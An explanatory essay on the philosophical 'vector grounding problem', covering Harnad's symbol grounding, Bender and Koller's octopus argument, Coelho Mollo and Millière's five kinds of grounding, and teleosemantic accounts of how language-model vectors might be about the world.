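# Coelho Mollo and Millière's Five Kinds of Grounding

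## Whether a language model's vectors can be about the world

The vector grounding problem is the question of whether a language model's internal states, and the text it produces, can be about things in the world, or whether they mean something only because human readers take them to. A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. A chatbot asked about uranium produces sentences that seem to be about uranium, but a model trained only on text has encountered uranium only through sentences about it.

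Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Both are philosophers. Dimitri Coelho Mollo is at Umeå University in Sweden, and Raphaël Millière was at Columbia University when the preprint came out. They posted it in April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, and revised it heavily in June 2025. The journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published the final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), on 27 February 2026. In its abstract they argue that language models in general can have states that are about the world. This is a slightly bolder claim than in the preprint's abstract, where they singled out models trained further on human feedback.

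Coelho Mollo and Millière adapted the name "vector grounding problem" from the symbol grounding problem, which the psychologist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 for an older kind of artificial intelligence.

### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, was writing about symbolic AI. Programmers wrote facts and rules into a machine as strings of symbols, and the machine combined the strings into new ones. Harnad stressed that such a machine manipulates symbols only by their shapes, and that the shapes are arbitrary. A rule that operates on the string "block on table" would work just as well if the programmer had replaced every word with a squiggle. People can read the strings as describing blocks and tables, but Harnad complained that this reading comes from the people, and that the meaning of the symbols is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

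Harnad's example is someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up "zebra" and finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Not knowing what those characters mean, the learner looks them up too, but every entry leads only to more entries, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round.

He thought the task difficult but possible for a person who already speaks another language. Cryptologists do something similar when they decipher an ancient script, and they succeed because they can draw on a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. He thought it impossible to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, and he argued that a purely symbolic machine is in that position. In a footnote he added that the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature to hand, including computer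 programs, which is close to what a language model gets.

Dictionaries are useful to people who already know some words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), a later study of the same regress, starts from this observation. The regress stops once a reader has learned enough of the defining words from some other source, which raises the question of how small that starting vocabulary could be. The symbol grounding problem is about where the first words get their meaning.

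Harnad took the symbol grounding problem to be a problem for anyone using a symbol system as a model of the mind. An engineer who only wants a working automated dictionary has no reason to care whether its symbols mean anything in themselves. Harnad suspected, though, that grounding the symbols might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### From text to vectors

Language models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They are not symbol systems in Harnad's sense, and he wrote that a network escapes the symbol grounding problem as long as it is not meant to be a symbol system. A rough picture of what happens inside a language model helps explain why the problem still arises.

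A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model encodes each token as a vector, a list of numbers. According to Quanta Magazine, the list has 4,096 numbers per word in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's older GPT-3. Layers of arithmetic then turn these vectors into new ones that reflect the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The last layer produces a probability for every token that might follow.

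In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to get those probabilities right. For example, given the first four words of "The dog buried its bone", the model spreads its probabilities over the entire vocabulary. The training procedure compares this spread with the actual next word and adjusts the connection strengths to make "bone" a little more probable in that spot and everything else a little less. It then repeats the process for each following token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run through billions or trillions of examples this way, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

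Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "dog" and "puppy", have vectors that lie close together. The underlying idea, which linguists in the 1950s called the distributional hypothesis, is that one can infer a good deal about what a word means from the words that appear around it. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast these vectors with Harnad's symbols. Any squiggle could have been the symbol for "dog", whereas the position of the vector for "dog" reflects how people use the word, though most directly how they use it next to other words.

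A pre-trained model can continue any text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be an answer. Developers therefore train the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then through preference tuning, in which judges compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgements to train a second model to predict which answers the judges would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the second model, while keeping its behaviour reasonably close to what it was before. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without the second model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the rejected ones.

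In the June 2025 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière give a simplified example in which judges rate answers only for factual accuracy. Suppose the model gives two fluent answers, one placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other in Rome. The judges prefer the first, and training strengthens whatever inside the model made that answer likely. Success now depends on where the tower is as well as on which words tend to follow which, and much of their case that a language model's vectors can be about the world rests on that difference. The model's connection to the tower still depends on the judges, who can be mistaken. For mathematics and computer code, developers also use a variant of this training that rewards answers whose correctness can be verified.

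### The problem stated

Harnad's question about symbols also applies to vectors. A language model's computations respond only to the numerical values of its vectors, which it got by training on text. Do any of its internal states, or the outputs they help to cause, represent anything beyond patterns in language, and do they do so independently of the meaning that human interpreters project onto them?

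Harnad's exemption for networks does not cover language models trained only on text. The networks he had in mind took in something like the image of a horse on a retina and learned, with feedback, to attach the name "horse" to it. A text-only model receives the name without the image. Many current models also take images, but the text-only case is the hard one, and Coelho Mollo and Millière want an answer that covers it.

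In this debate, a representation is a state or sign that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what it is about. The content of a map of Paris, for example, is the city, and the map is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state or output has whether or not an outside interpreter gives it any.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of words that ants happen to trace in the sand, which aren't about anything on their own. Suppose the tracks spell "the tide is coming in". A passer-by can read them and may even move a towel, but the ants' movements had nothing to do with the tide, and the tracks meant nothing until someone read them. When a person on the same beach says "the tide is coming in", the sentence is about the tide even if nobody hears it. Coelho Mollo and Millière put the output of a random sentence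 generator in the same category as the ants' tracks. The vector grounding problem is whether a language model's output belongs there too.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use "intrinsic meaning" slightly more broadly than Harnad does. For Harnad, the symbols printed in a book have no intrinsic meaning, because their meaning derives from what is in people's heads. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a speaker's words get their meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions, but they still count the words as intrinsically meaningful because no *interpreter* has to supply the meaning. A printed sentence would presumably have intrinsic meaning in their sense but not in Harnad's. The difference matters for language models because everything a model has to work with came from human writers. On Harnad's usage, that alone seems to rule out intrinsic meaning. On theirs, a model's vectors could get their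 meaning from human writers and still have it intrinsically, so the open question is whether the vectors get any meaning at all.

Nor do they claim that language models understand anything: a system can have states with content, they hold, without having a mind.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that a language model's vectors cannot be about the world comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for long enough it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. One day O cuts the cable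 and starts answering A in B's place.

O gets by as long as A and B make small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear comes after A, who grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to turn them into a weapon. O cannot help, and A would discover the deception if A lived long enough.

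Bender and Koller want the reader to conclude that O never learned what any of the words meant, even when its replies were perfect. A took "Cool idea, great job!" as praise because A assumed someone had meant it that way. A supplied all of the message's meaning, as the passer-by did with the ants.

In the argument behind the story, Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker might use the expression to get across. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A second set of pairs, (*e*, *s*), links each expression to its standing meaning in a language, the part that stays constant from one use to the next. A system trained only to predict strings of text receives many *e*'s but never an *i* or an *s*, so they conclude that nothing in its training could teach it how to match expressions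 with either one.

The bear example is the weakest part of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They tried the plea for help on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" The chatbots of 2026 give sensible advice about sticks and bears. They were trained on an enormous amount of text about both, while the octopus had only the small talk of two castaways, so its failure may show only that it had too little text to learn from. But a good answer doesn't settle whether a chatbot understands what it says, because the catapult example was meant to show that a reply can pass without meaning anything to its sender.

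The formal argument is harder to refute. It depends on the premise that the *e*'s alone carry no usable trace of what people were talking about. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject that premise, arguing that people's dealings with the world leave an imprint on the text. Bender and Koller also use "language model" to mean a system trained *only* on string prediction, so a chatbot that has been through preference tuning falls outside their definition. A defender of the octopus argument would have to argue separately that the judges' verdicts add nothing of the right kind.

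### One word for several problems

Bender and Koller present their argument as a continuation of Harnad's, including his dictionary example, but they use "grounding" in a different sense. Harnad wanted to tie symbols to sensory input, while Bender and Koller want to tie expressions to speakers' intentions. Engineers who build language systems often mean only that the system draws its answers from a store of facts. Connecting a chatbot to a database grounds it in this last sense, but does not show that any of its vectors are about a dog.

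Coelho Mollo and Millière thought they had to clarify the word "grounding" before they could answer whether a language model's vectors can be about the world. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, a site for philosophers of mind, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that "meaning" is ambiguous too, since it can refer to what a thought is about, what a speaker intends or what a word conventionally stands for. They restrict themselves to the content of internal states and of the outputs those states help to produce. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, is essential to Harnad's problem or to theirs.

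The physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, finds the five-way distinction useful but doubts that a language model's ties between words and things can be treated as wholly separate from its ties between words and other words. Rhee's reason is that the model must have acquired any ties between words and things through the ties between words.

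## How to tell the five kinds of grounding apart

People who call a system "grounded" usually don't specify both what is being linked and what it is linked to. Knowing the second is normally enough to tell which of the five kinds of grounding they mean, as Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them in the preprint of their paper. The paper illustrates each kind with the internal state that stands for the word "dog" in a speaker or a machine.

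| The link leads to | Kind of grounding | Example with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| A thing in the world | Referential | The state for "dog" connects to a dog |
| A representation of perception or movement in the same system | Sensorimotor | It connects to a sensory image of a dog |
| Other words | Relational | It connects to the states for "pet" and "furry" |
| Another speaker's understanding | Communicative | Two speakers adjust how they read an exchange until both are using the same concept of a dog |
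| Information in a store of knowledge | Epistemic | It connects to stored facts about dogs |

A software company that advertises a chatbot "grounded in your own documents" means epistemic grounding, while a psychologist who writes that concepts are grounded in perception means sensorimotor grounding. When it's unclear what a word or concept is supposed to be connected to, it helps to ask what would break the connection. Deleting a database would break epistemic grounding in that database, but it wouldn't affect the connection between "dog" and "furry", which is relational grounding.

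### Things, senses and other words

Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. The definition leaves the mechanism open, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect it to differ between, for example, a map and a belief. The idea comes from the philosophy of reference, which studies how a name such as "Paris" picks out a city. They also see a close relative in what the linguist Barbara Partee called "language-to-world grounding" in 1981. Partee was concerned with expressions in a language, but Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the idea to states inside a head or a machine, which is necessary for it to apply to vectors.

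Sensorimotor grounding comes from cognitive psychology, particularly Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory of perceptual symbol systems, according to which people think with stored traces of perception. The preprint's main example is the word "football", which has sensorimotor grounding if a system's representation of it reduces to, or has a built-in connection with, the system's representations of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of boot on ball. The definition mentions only representations, not an actual ball. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, likewise places both sensorimotor and relational links "inside the mind".

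The notion of relational grounding also comes from Partee, under the name "language-to-language grounding". A learner picks up what words mean partly by accepting certain sentences as true, especially sentences that the community would not give up whatever the evidence. For example, "Bachelors are unmarried males" ties "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male". Inferential role semantics, a theory in philosophy, goes further and identifies a word's meaning with the inferences it supports. On this theory, "and" gets its meaning from inferences such as the one from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". Distributional semantics instead uses statistics about which words occur near each other.

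Words with similar co-occurrence statistics can differ in what they imply. "Hot" and "cold" turn up in much the same sentences, though one rules out the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it plausible that a language model's vectors capture some inferential structure as well as co-occurrence. They also admit that "relational" is a loose label, since every kind of grounding relates one thing to another.

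### Common ground between speakers

Communicative grounding, a concept from the psychology of conversation, is the process of building common ground, meaning mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe two pianists, Alan and Barbara, who have to settle on the same Mozart duet and then keep time with each other. They need common ground even to settle on the piece. For example, one person asks a question, the other answers, and the first acknowledges the answer. Both then have evidence that they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, as *Is That Clear?* (2026) puts it in a study of clarifying questions.

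*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Brennan also co-authored, reports an experiment on whether AI models do this work. Pairs of partners worked with pictures of baskets that have no everyday names. One partner, the director, saw twelve baskets in a set order and described them over text chat. The other, the matcher, had the same twelve mixed with four extras and tried to reproduce the order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, reshuffled each time. Either partner could be a person or GPT-5.2, then a new OpenAI model. In total, 89 pairs finished.

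Human pairs placed about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the last, using fewer words as they went. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and by the third was calling it the "scary rodent". Pairs made up of two copies of GPT-5.2 started at 92% and ended at 77%. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs at the start and did not reduce the number in later rounds. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points a round.

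Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground. The wordiness of its conversations supports this conclusion better than its falling accuracy does. Some of the errors arose because the AI director began describing baskets in the wrong order, which looks more like losing its place in a list than failing to build common ground. The main experiment also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep the chat quick. In a follow-up with reasoning switched on, pairs of copies scored above 90% in nearly every round, though Zeng and colleagues ran each setting at most twice. The conversations were still long and repetitive.

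In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a collection of 6,120 multi-turn exchanges, ten models tended to ask for clarification too rarely, whereas GPT-5.2 asked the basket matchers and directors for confirmation far too often. Zeng and colleagues had suggested in their instructions that the model confirm when necessary, but it confirmed routinely, whether or not its partner was confused. The two findings are compatible, because in both cases the models were bad at judging when a partner needed a question.

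### A store of knowledge

Epistemic grounding comes from engineering. For example, MYCIN, a 1970s expert system, searched a store of medical facts and rules to identify possible blood infections from a patient's symptoms and recommend treatments. Coelho Mollo and Millière see two ways a language model might have the same kind of grounding. Developers can connect it to an external database from which it retrieves information, or its own connection strengths may work as a knowledge base, since pre-training leaves a good deal of factual information in them.

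Google's FACTS benchmarks test both, but "grounding" in them refers only to answers based on a document that the user supplies. Google DeepMind (2024) counted an answer as accurate if the document fully supported it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated this test and combined it with separate tests of memory, web search and image questions. For the grounding test, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and each request came with an instruction to use only the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 grade the answers. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or if it is evasive, such as telling someone who asked why revenue fell that the company "faced challenges".

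Sticking to a document and remembering facts seem to be separate skills, because models rank differently on tests of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74% on the documents, ahead of its successor Gemini 3 Pro at 69%. On the memory test, which consists of factual questions without web access, Gemini 3 Pro led by 76% to 63%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus beat OpenAI's o3 by 62% to 36% on documents but lost by 31% to 57% on memory. The judges are fairly imprecise, however. On 320 answers that people had also rated, one judge matched the human verdict 76% of the time and the other 72%.

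An answer counts as grounded if the document supports it, even if the document is wrong. For example, if the document states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an answer that repeats the mistake should still count as grounded.

### One word with five ties

Real systems tend to mix several kinds of grounding, so a made-up example (not from Coelho Mollo and Millière) may show the differences more clearly. Suppose a weather assistant tells a user that rain is on the way. Its word "rain" may be tied to actual rain (referential), to the assistant's encoding of radar images (sensorimotor), to the word "wet" (relational), to a check on which city the user means (communicative) and to a forecast database (epistemic). A good assistant might have all five, but one can build a device with any one of them alone.

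Suppose a garden alarm prints "rain" when water closes a circuit. The printed word stands for rain much as a map of Paris stands for Paris, but the alarm has no pictures, other words, conversations or records to connect it with. The closed circuit only links the word to the rain, though one might call it a sensory representation. Whether the word has its meaning intrinsically is a separate question.

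A program that labels green patches on a video game's radar screen "rain" has linked a word to an image, although no rain has fallen. The link between the words "rain" and "wet" is harder to isolate. Ordinary text won't work as an example because Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world influences what people write. But a small model could be trained on text in which a random generator kept putting "wet" after "rain". It would learn to expect the second word after the first, without any influence from actual weather.

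Communicative and epistemic grounding are easy to build. A telephone menu can ask a caller who says "rain" which city they mean, read the name back for confirmation and transfer the call without having any weather information. A lookup program can match "rain" to a column in a forecast database even if the figures in that column are invented.

Users may not notice which kinds of grounding an assistant lacks. *Is That Clear?* warns that people who answer an assistant's clarifying questions may feel better understood and so put less effort into checking its answers, even when those answers contain errors.

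### Cases that are hard to sort

Bender and Koller's link between expressions and communicative intents is hard to classify. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat it as communicative grounding, with some justification, since working out what a speaker intends is part of reaching common ground. But the intention belongs to one speaker, whereas grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense is something two people do together. A castaway who shouts "bear!" with nobody in earshot has a communicative intent but no one to reach common ground with. The intent is also about the bear, so the link involves referential grounding too. It is probably best to treat it as two links, one from the word to the intent and another from the intent to the animal. An argument that a model never gets from words to a speaker's intent would then leave open whether it can connect the word to the bear in some other way.

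Static grounding is also hard to classify. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding ‘Grounding’ in NLP*, distinguish it from dynamic grounding. In static grounding, a person asks for the weather and the system looks it up and answers, on the assumption that the database is accurate. In dynamic grounding, the person and the system exchange questions and confirmations to establish what the person wants before the system looks anything up. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss both under communicative grounding. By the test of where the link leads, though, static grounding is mostly epistemic, because the link leads to a database and the only common ground is the unchecked assumption that the database is accurate.

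Assistants that remember earlier conversations blur the same boundary. Suppose a user and an assistant agree that "the office" means the Leeds branch, and the assistant saves a note of this. A week later, "the office" is linked to a stored record, but the record contains something the two agreed on. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether common ground survives when a system compresses a conversation into memory and retrieves it in a later session.

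*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) rates benchmarks in a way that offers a workable rule for telling epistemic from communicative grounding. A benchmark gets the highest rating for common ground only if it scores how a system establishes, maintains or repairs shared understanding. Testing whether the system remembers and applies facts that the user stated is not enough. By that rule, reading back the note about Leeds is epistemic, while noticing that the user now means a different office is communicative.

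The border between epistemic and relational grounding is vague too. Cojocariu allows a knowledge base to be informal, and gives text and culture as examples. If a whole culture's writing counts, then so does a model's training text, and almost any link between words becomes a link to stored knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière run the same risk when they let a model's weights count as a knowledge base, because the weights also hold its word-to-word patterns. The two kinds would stay distinct if a knowledge base had to be something that someone can replace or correct without changing the rest of the system.

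### An earlier attempt to sort the term

Chandu and colleagues wanted to unite the uses of "grounding" that Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to separate. They noticed that language technology researchers used the word for almost any link between text and data or images, while cognitive scientists used it for building common ground. After examining a selection of papers from 1980 to 2020 with the term in their titles or abstracts, they argued that the cognitive scientists' definition covers the language technology researchers' usage and also shows what those researchers' work leaves out.

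Their scheme has three dimensions. Coordination separates static from dynamic grounding. Purviews are four stages on the way to common ground. An agent locates a thing, such as a blue sweater, checks it against existing knowledge, applies common sense about the situation, and settles into a usage shared with one particular person. Constraints, which they adapt from Clark and Brennan, describe the medium, for example whether both parties can see the same data or go back and revise what they said.

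Locating the sweater involves referential or sensorimotor grounding, checking it against existing knowledge is epistemic, and a shared personal usage is communicative. Chandu and colleagues treat all of these as parts of one fuller form of grounding and advise their field to prioritize dynamic grounding. Their scheme is probably more useful for somebody building an assistant, because it describes how a link is made and through what medium. It helps little in deciding whether a representation is about anything, since in static grounding the database counts as the truth.

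Other researchers have made some of the same distinctions. Schlangen (2023) lists conversational grounding and multimodal grounding as separate processes that anchor an agent in its situation. Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann (2025), in *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, find that even "common ground" is a heavily loaded term, with meanings ranging from two people's shared experiences to general common sense.

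In the last of Chandu and colleagues' four stages, the parties need only agree with each other, even if what they agree on is false. The human pair with the "scary rodent" reached this stage because both knew which basket the phrase referred to, though there was no rodent.

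## Why only referential grounding answers the question

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach their answer by elimination. They ask of each kind of grounding whether it offers a way off the merry-go-round of Harnad's dictionary. In steps, the argument of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 preprint runs roughly like this:

1. A representation has intrinsic meaning only if it is about something in the world, whether or not anyone interprets it.
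2. Linking one representation to another makes the first about the world only if the second already is.
3. Sensorimotor, relational and communicative grounding link representations to other representations, whether in the system's own senses, in its vocabulary or in another speaker's head.
4. Epistemic grounding links representations to a store of knowledge, and the entries in that store are representations too.
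5. So none of these four can explain, alone, how a representation comes to be about anything.
6. Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about.
7. So, of the five, only referential grounding answers the question.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which denies only that meaning could begin with links between representations. Meaning can still pass from one representation to another. A child who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra can learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse", and the new word is then about zebras. So the other four kinds of grounding could still help. Coelho Mollo and Millière need this to be possible, since they think a language model's vectors get their connection to the world through other people's words.

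The argument is convincing for communicative and epistemic grounding. Two speakers who settle which office they mean rely on thoughts about offices that each already had. A table of rainfall figures is about rain only because something outside the table, such as a rain gauge or a person with a notebook, made the figures depend on the rain. Even Cojocariu, who thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, accepts that only referential grounding is relevant to it. Sensorimotor and relational grounding are harder to dismiss.

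### Is the conclusion true by definition?

Step 6 is just the preprint's definition of referential grounding. Someone who asks what connects representations to the world learns nothing from being told that it is whatever connects them. Similarly, if nineteenth-century doctors had defined "the malaria agent" as whatever causes malaria, they could have correctly said that only the malaria agent causes malaria without knowing anything about the parasite.

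Step 7 is therefore close to a truism. Steps 3 to 5 could be false, because they make claims about particular mechanisms, but the definition causes trouble for them too. If referential grounding is whatever connects words to the things they refer to, it isn't a competitor to the other four kinds. If contact through the senses turned out to connect "dog" to dogs, sensorimotor grounding would be a form of referential grounding, and its different name would be no reason to eliminate it.

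In the abstract of the published version, Coelho Mollo and Millière call referential grounding the only kind essential to solving the problem, while in their Brains Blog post they call it the most fundamental. The second description is easier to defend because it allows one of the other kinds to help establish the connection to the world. Either way, the claim is informative only if they can say what establishes that connection.

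### Information and error

In the published abstract, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. The first is that a system's internal states stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world. A state stands in such a relation when causes produce a correlation between it and something else, so that the state carries information about that thing. The second is that the state has a selection history that gives it the function of carrying this information. Evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because of the information it carried. Both conditions come from teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories that explain what a state is about partly by what it is for.

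Smoke shows why the first condition isn't enough. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, but few people would say that smoke *represents* fire. Correlations like this are everywhere in nature. Some theorists add that a system has to use the information, as a forest ranger does when he sees smoke and sends a fire engine. This requirement helps, but it doesn't explain how the ranger could be wrong.

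Suppose a ranger sees smoke from a film crew's smoke machine and concludes that there is a fire. The ranger is mistaken, though the smoke is not, and a theory of content has to explain why. If the ranger's inner state is about whatever it correlates with, and both fires and smoke machines set it off, then it is about "fire or smoke machine" and was correct this time too. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so the state could never be wrong, and a state that can never be wrong isn't a representation in the sense that matters in this debate.

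Selection history supplies the missing standard. Neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, fire when an edge is in view. On the teleosemantic account, evolution kept them because their firing went along with real edges, so their function is to signal edges. Firing when no edge is present is an error because the neuron has failed to perform that function. The June 2025 text uses a Kanizsa figure as its example of error. In the best-known one, three black discs, each missing a wedge, make people see the outline of a white triangle where the paper is blank.

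A state can also be wrong most of the time and keep its content. Prey animals often react to a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator may be fatal. If a rabbit bolts at every rustle, its alarm state may correlate better with wind than with foxes. A theory based on correlation alone would struggle to explain why the alarm is about foxes, whereas a teleosemanticist can point out that the alarm survived because it helped when there was a fox.

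The two conditions may be too easy to meet. In a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also choose the internal states of a PID controller, which can keep an oven at a steady temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept that such a controller represents temperature, since they don't think that having content requires a mind. Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, rejected the whole approach, arguing that no set of causal relations can add up to meaning. Someone who agrees with Stegemann can still accept every step of the elimination argument, because it shows only where the answer must lie, and the case for this particular answer depends on teleosemantics.

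### Harnad's remedy

Harnad had proposed his own solution in 1990, with two kinds of inner representation. Iconic representations are transformed copies of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the shape a horse projects onto the retina. Categorical representations keep only the features that identify a category, such as those that horses share and that distinguish them from other things. A system attaches the name "horse" to the categorical representation and can then combine names it has learned this way to describe things it has never encountered. Harnad expected a neural network to find the features and a symbol system to combine the names.

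Coelho Mollo and Millière classify this as sensorimotor grounding and reject it under step 3. An icon of a horse is a representation, so we still need to explain why it is about horses. They argue that if it is about horses because it resembles them, then the resemblance is what connects the icon to horses, and resemblance isn't part of sensorimotor grounding as they define it.

They support this with a thought experiment in the 2023 preprint. Scientists in the distant future fit millions of people at birth with an implant, the sensorigraph, which records all their sensory input and every movement they make. The scientists then train a neural network, the S-model, on the recordings. It splits them into clips of perhaps five seconds, encodes each clip as a vector and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. The S-model's states for "dog" would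 be linked to barking, the feel of fur and the movements of throwing a stick. It would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could. But its only access to dogs would be through recordings of other people's experiences, just as a language model's only access is through other people's sentences.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that even maximal sensorimotor grounding does not guarantee referential grounding. They grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree. The thought experiment shows convincingly that adding pictures and sounds to the training data does not by itself connect a model to things in the world. It is weaker evidence that the S-model's states *aren't* about dogs. Dogs caused the relevant parts of the recordings, so the first condition looks easy to meet. Whether learning to predict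 clips meets the second condition is the same question that arises for a language model learning to predict words.

Nor does the S-model count against Harnad. He replied on 12 June 2023 in *Vector Grounding*, a post on his blog Skywritings (2023), after only skimming the paper, and said that it was about something other than what he had meant by symbol grounding. For Harnad, a speaker has directly grounded the word "apples" if the speaker can recognise and manipulate apples. The S-model has recordings of people picking up apples but has no way to pick one up. By this standard the S-model would lack direct grounding too. (Harnad would have to say more about an S-model that someone installed in a robot body. It might handle apples competently from the first minute, which would suggest that it had learned most of what it needed from the recordings.)

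In Harnad's view, most words don't need direct grounding. He cites research in which he and his colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest. A speaker has to ground a starting set like this through perception and action, and can then learn everything else from descriptions. An anonymous correspondent had suggested that language models might get their grounding from other people's experience, just as blind people learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad answered that blind people understand what they hear because they have grounded enough words in their own experience. A language model has no grounded words, so it can only define words using other ungrounded words.

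### Did they describe Harnad fairly?

Harnad's reply suggests that the 2023 paper's category of sensorimotor grounding does not describe his view fairly. Sensorimotor grounding in the paper's sense stays inside one system, whereas Harnad's link runs from a word to actual apples, through what the speaker can do with them. He agrees that the symbol grounding problem is all about referents. His proposal would fit better as a theory of referential grounding in which perception and action connect words to their referents. The misreading is understandable, since his terms "iconic" and "categorical" name inner representations. Harnad is more explicit in a later commentary, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, that sensory input is not enough and that a system must be able to act on the things its words refer to.

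According to Rhee, the published version widens the category to include direct contact between the world and a system's sensors and motors. That is fairer to Harnad, but it weakens step 3. Contact between a camera and an apple isn't a link between two representations, so the merry-go-round objection doesn't apply to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore need a separate argument that direct contact is neither necessary nor sufficient.

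Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that contact with the world isn't necessary for every word to refer, and isn't sufficient without the right learning history. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about it are about uranium because they learned of it through a chain of other people that leads back to the metal. And a model that takes in images may have learned only how pixels go together.

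Harnad could accept the uranium example, since he never asked for direct grounding of every word. But he wants each speaker to have grounded the first thousand words personally, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a system to rely entirely on others who have. The dictionary regress can't settle this disagreement. It shows that meaning has to enter language somewhere, and it does so when people handle things like apples. Harnad's position needs the further premise that a system cannot borrow all of its meaning.

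Harnad seems to hold that premise because he is asking a different question. He wants to know what it would take for words to mean something *to* the system that uses them, and says he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether the system's states are about something. A bank's computer might hold a state that is about a particular customer even though nothing means anything to the computer, in which case both sides could be right.

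### What a compass cannot tell its user

Relational grounding is the best candidate for a language model, because relations between words are what its training data most obviously contain. A small made-up example, not from Coelho Mollo and Millière, shows how far such relations can go. Let a model encode the four directions as vectors with two numbers each:

- north = (0, 1)
- south = (0, −1)
- east = (1, 0)
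- west = (−1, 0)

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two vectors. To calculate it, we multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Every vector here has length 1, so the division changes nothing. North and south have a similarity of (0 × 0) + (1 × −1) = −1, and so do east and west. Each of the other four pairs has a similarity of 0.

If we swap east and west, so that east is (−1, 0) and west is (1, 0), they still score −1 with each other and 0 with north and south, so all six similarities are unchanged. From the similarities alone, someone could work out that the four words form two pairs of opposites, but not which pair is north and south, or which word in each pair names which direction. Of the 24 ways to assign the four words to the four directions, the similarities rule out 16 and fit the other eight equally well.

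Ruling out 16 is still useful. If somebody points north and says "north", we can infer which direction "south" names, and pointing east and saying "east" settles the other two. Two links to the world therefore fix four words. Harnad's dictionary result is similar on a larger scale, with about a thousand words fixing all the others. In both cases, the structure extends the connection to the world from some words to the rest, but the first links have to come from outside the structure.

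A real vocabulary is less symmetrical than a compass. The vector for "sunrise" is presumably closer to "east" than to "west", so swapping only the two directions would change the similarities. One could swap "sunrise" with "sunset" as well, but further swaps would probably run into some asymmetry in how people use words. Even if no swaps were possible, the vectors wouldn't determine whether the words refer to directions or hours, because 12, 3, 6 and 9 on a clock face have the same arrangement as north, east, south and west.

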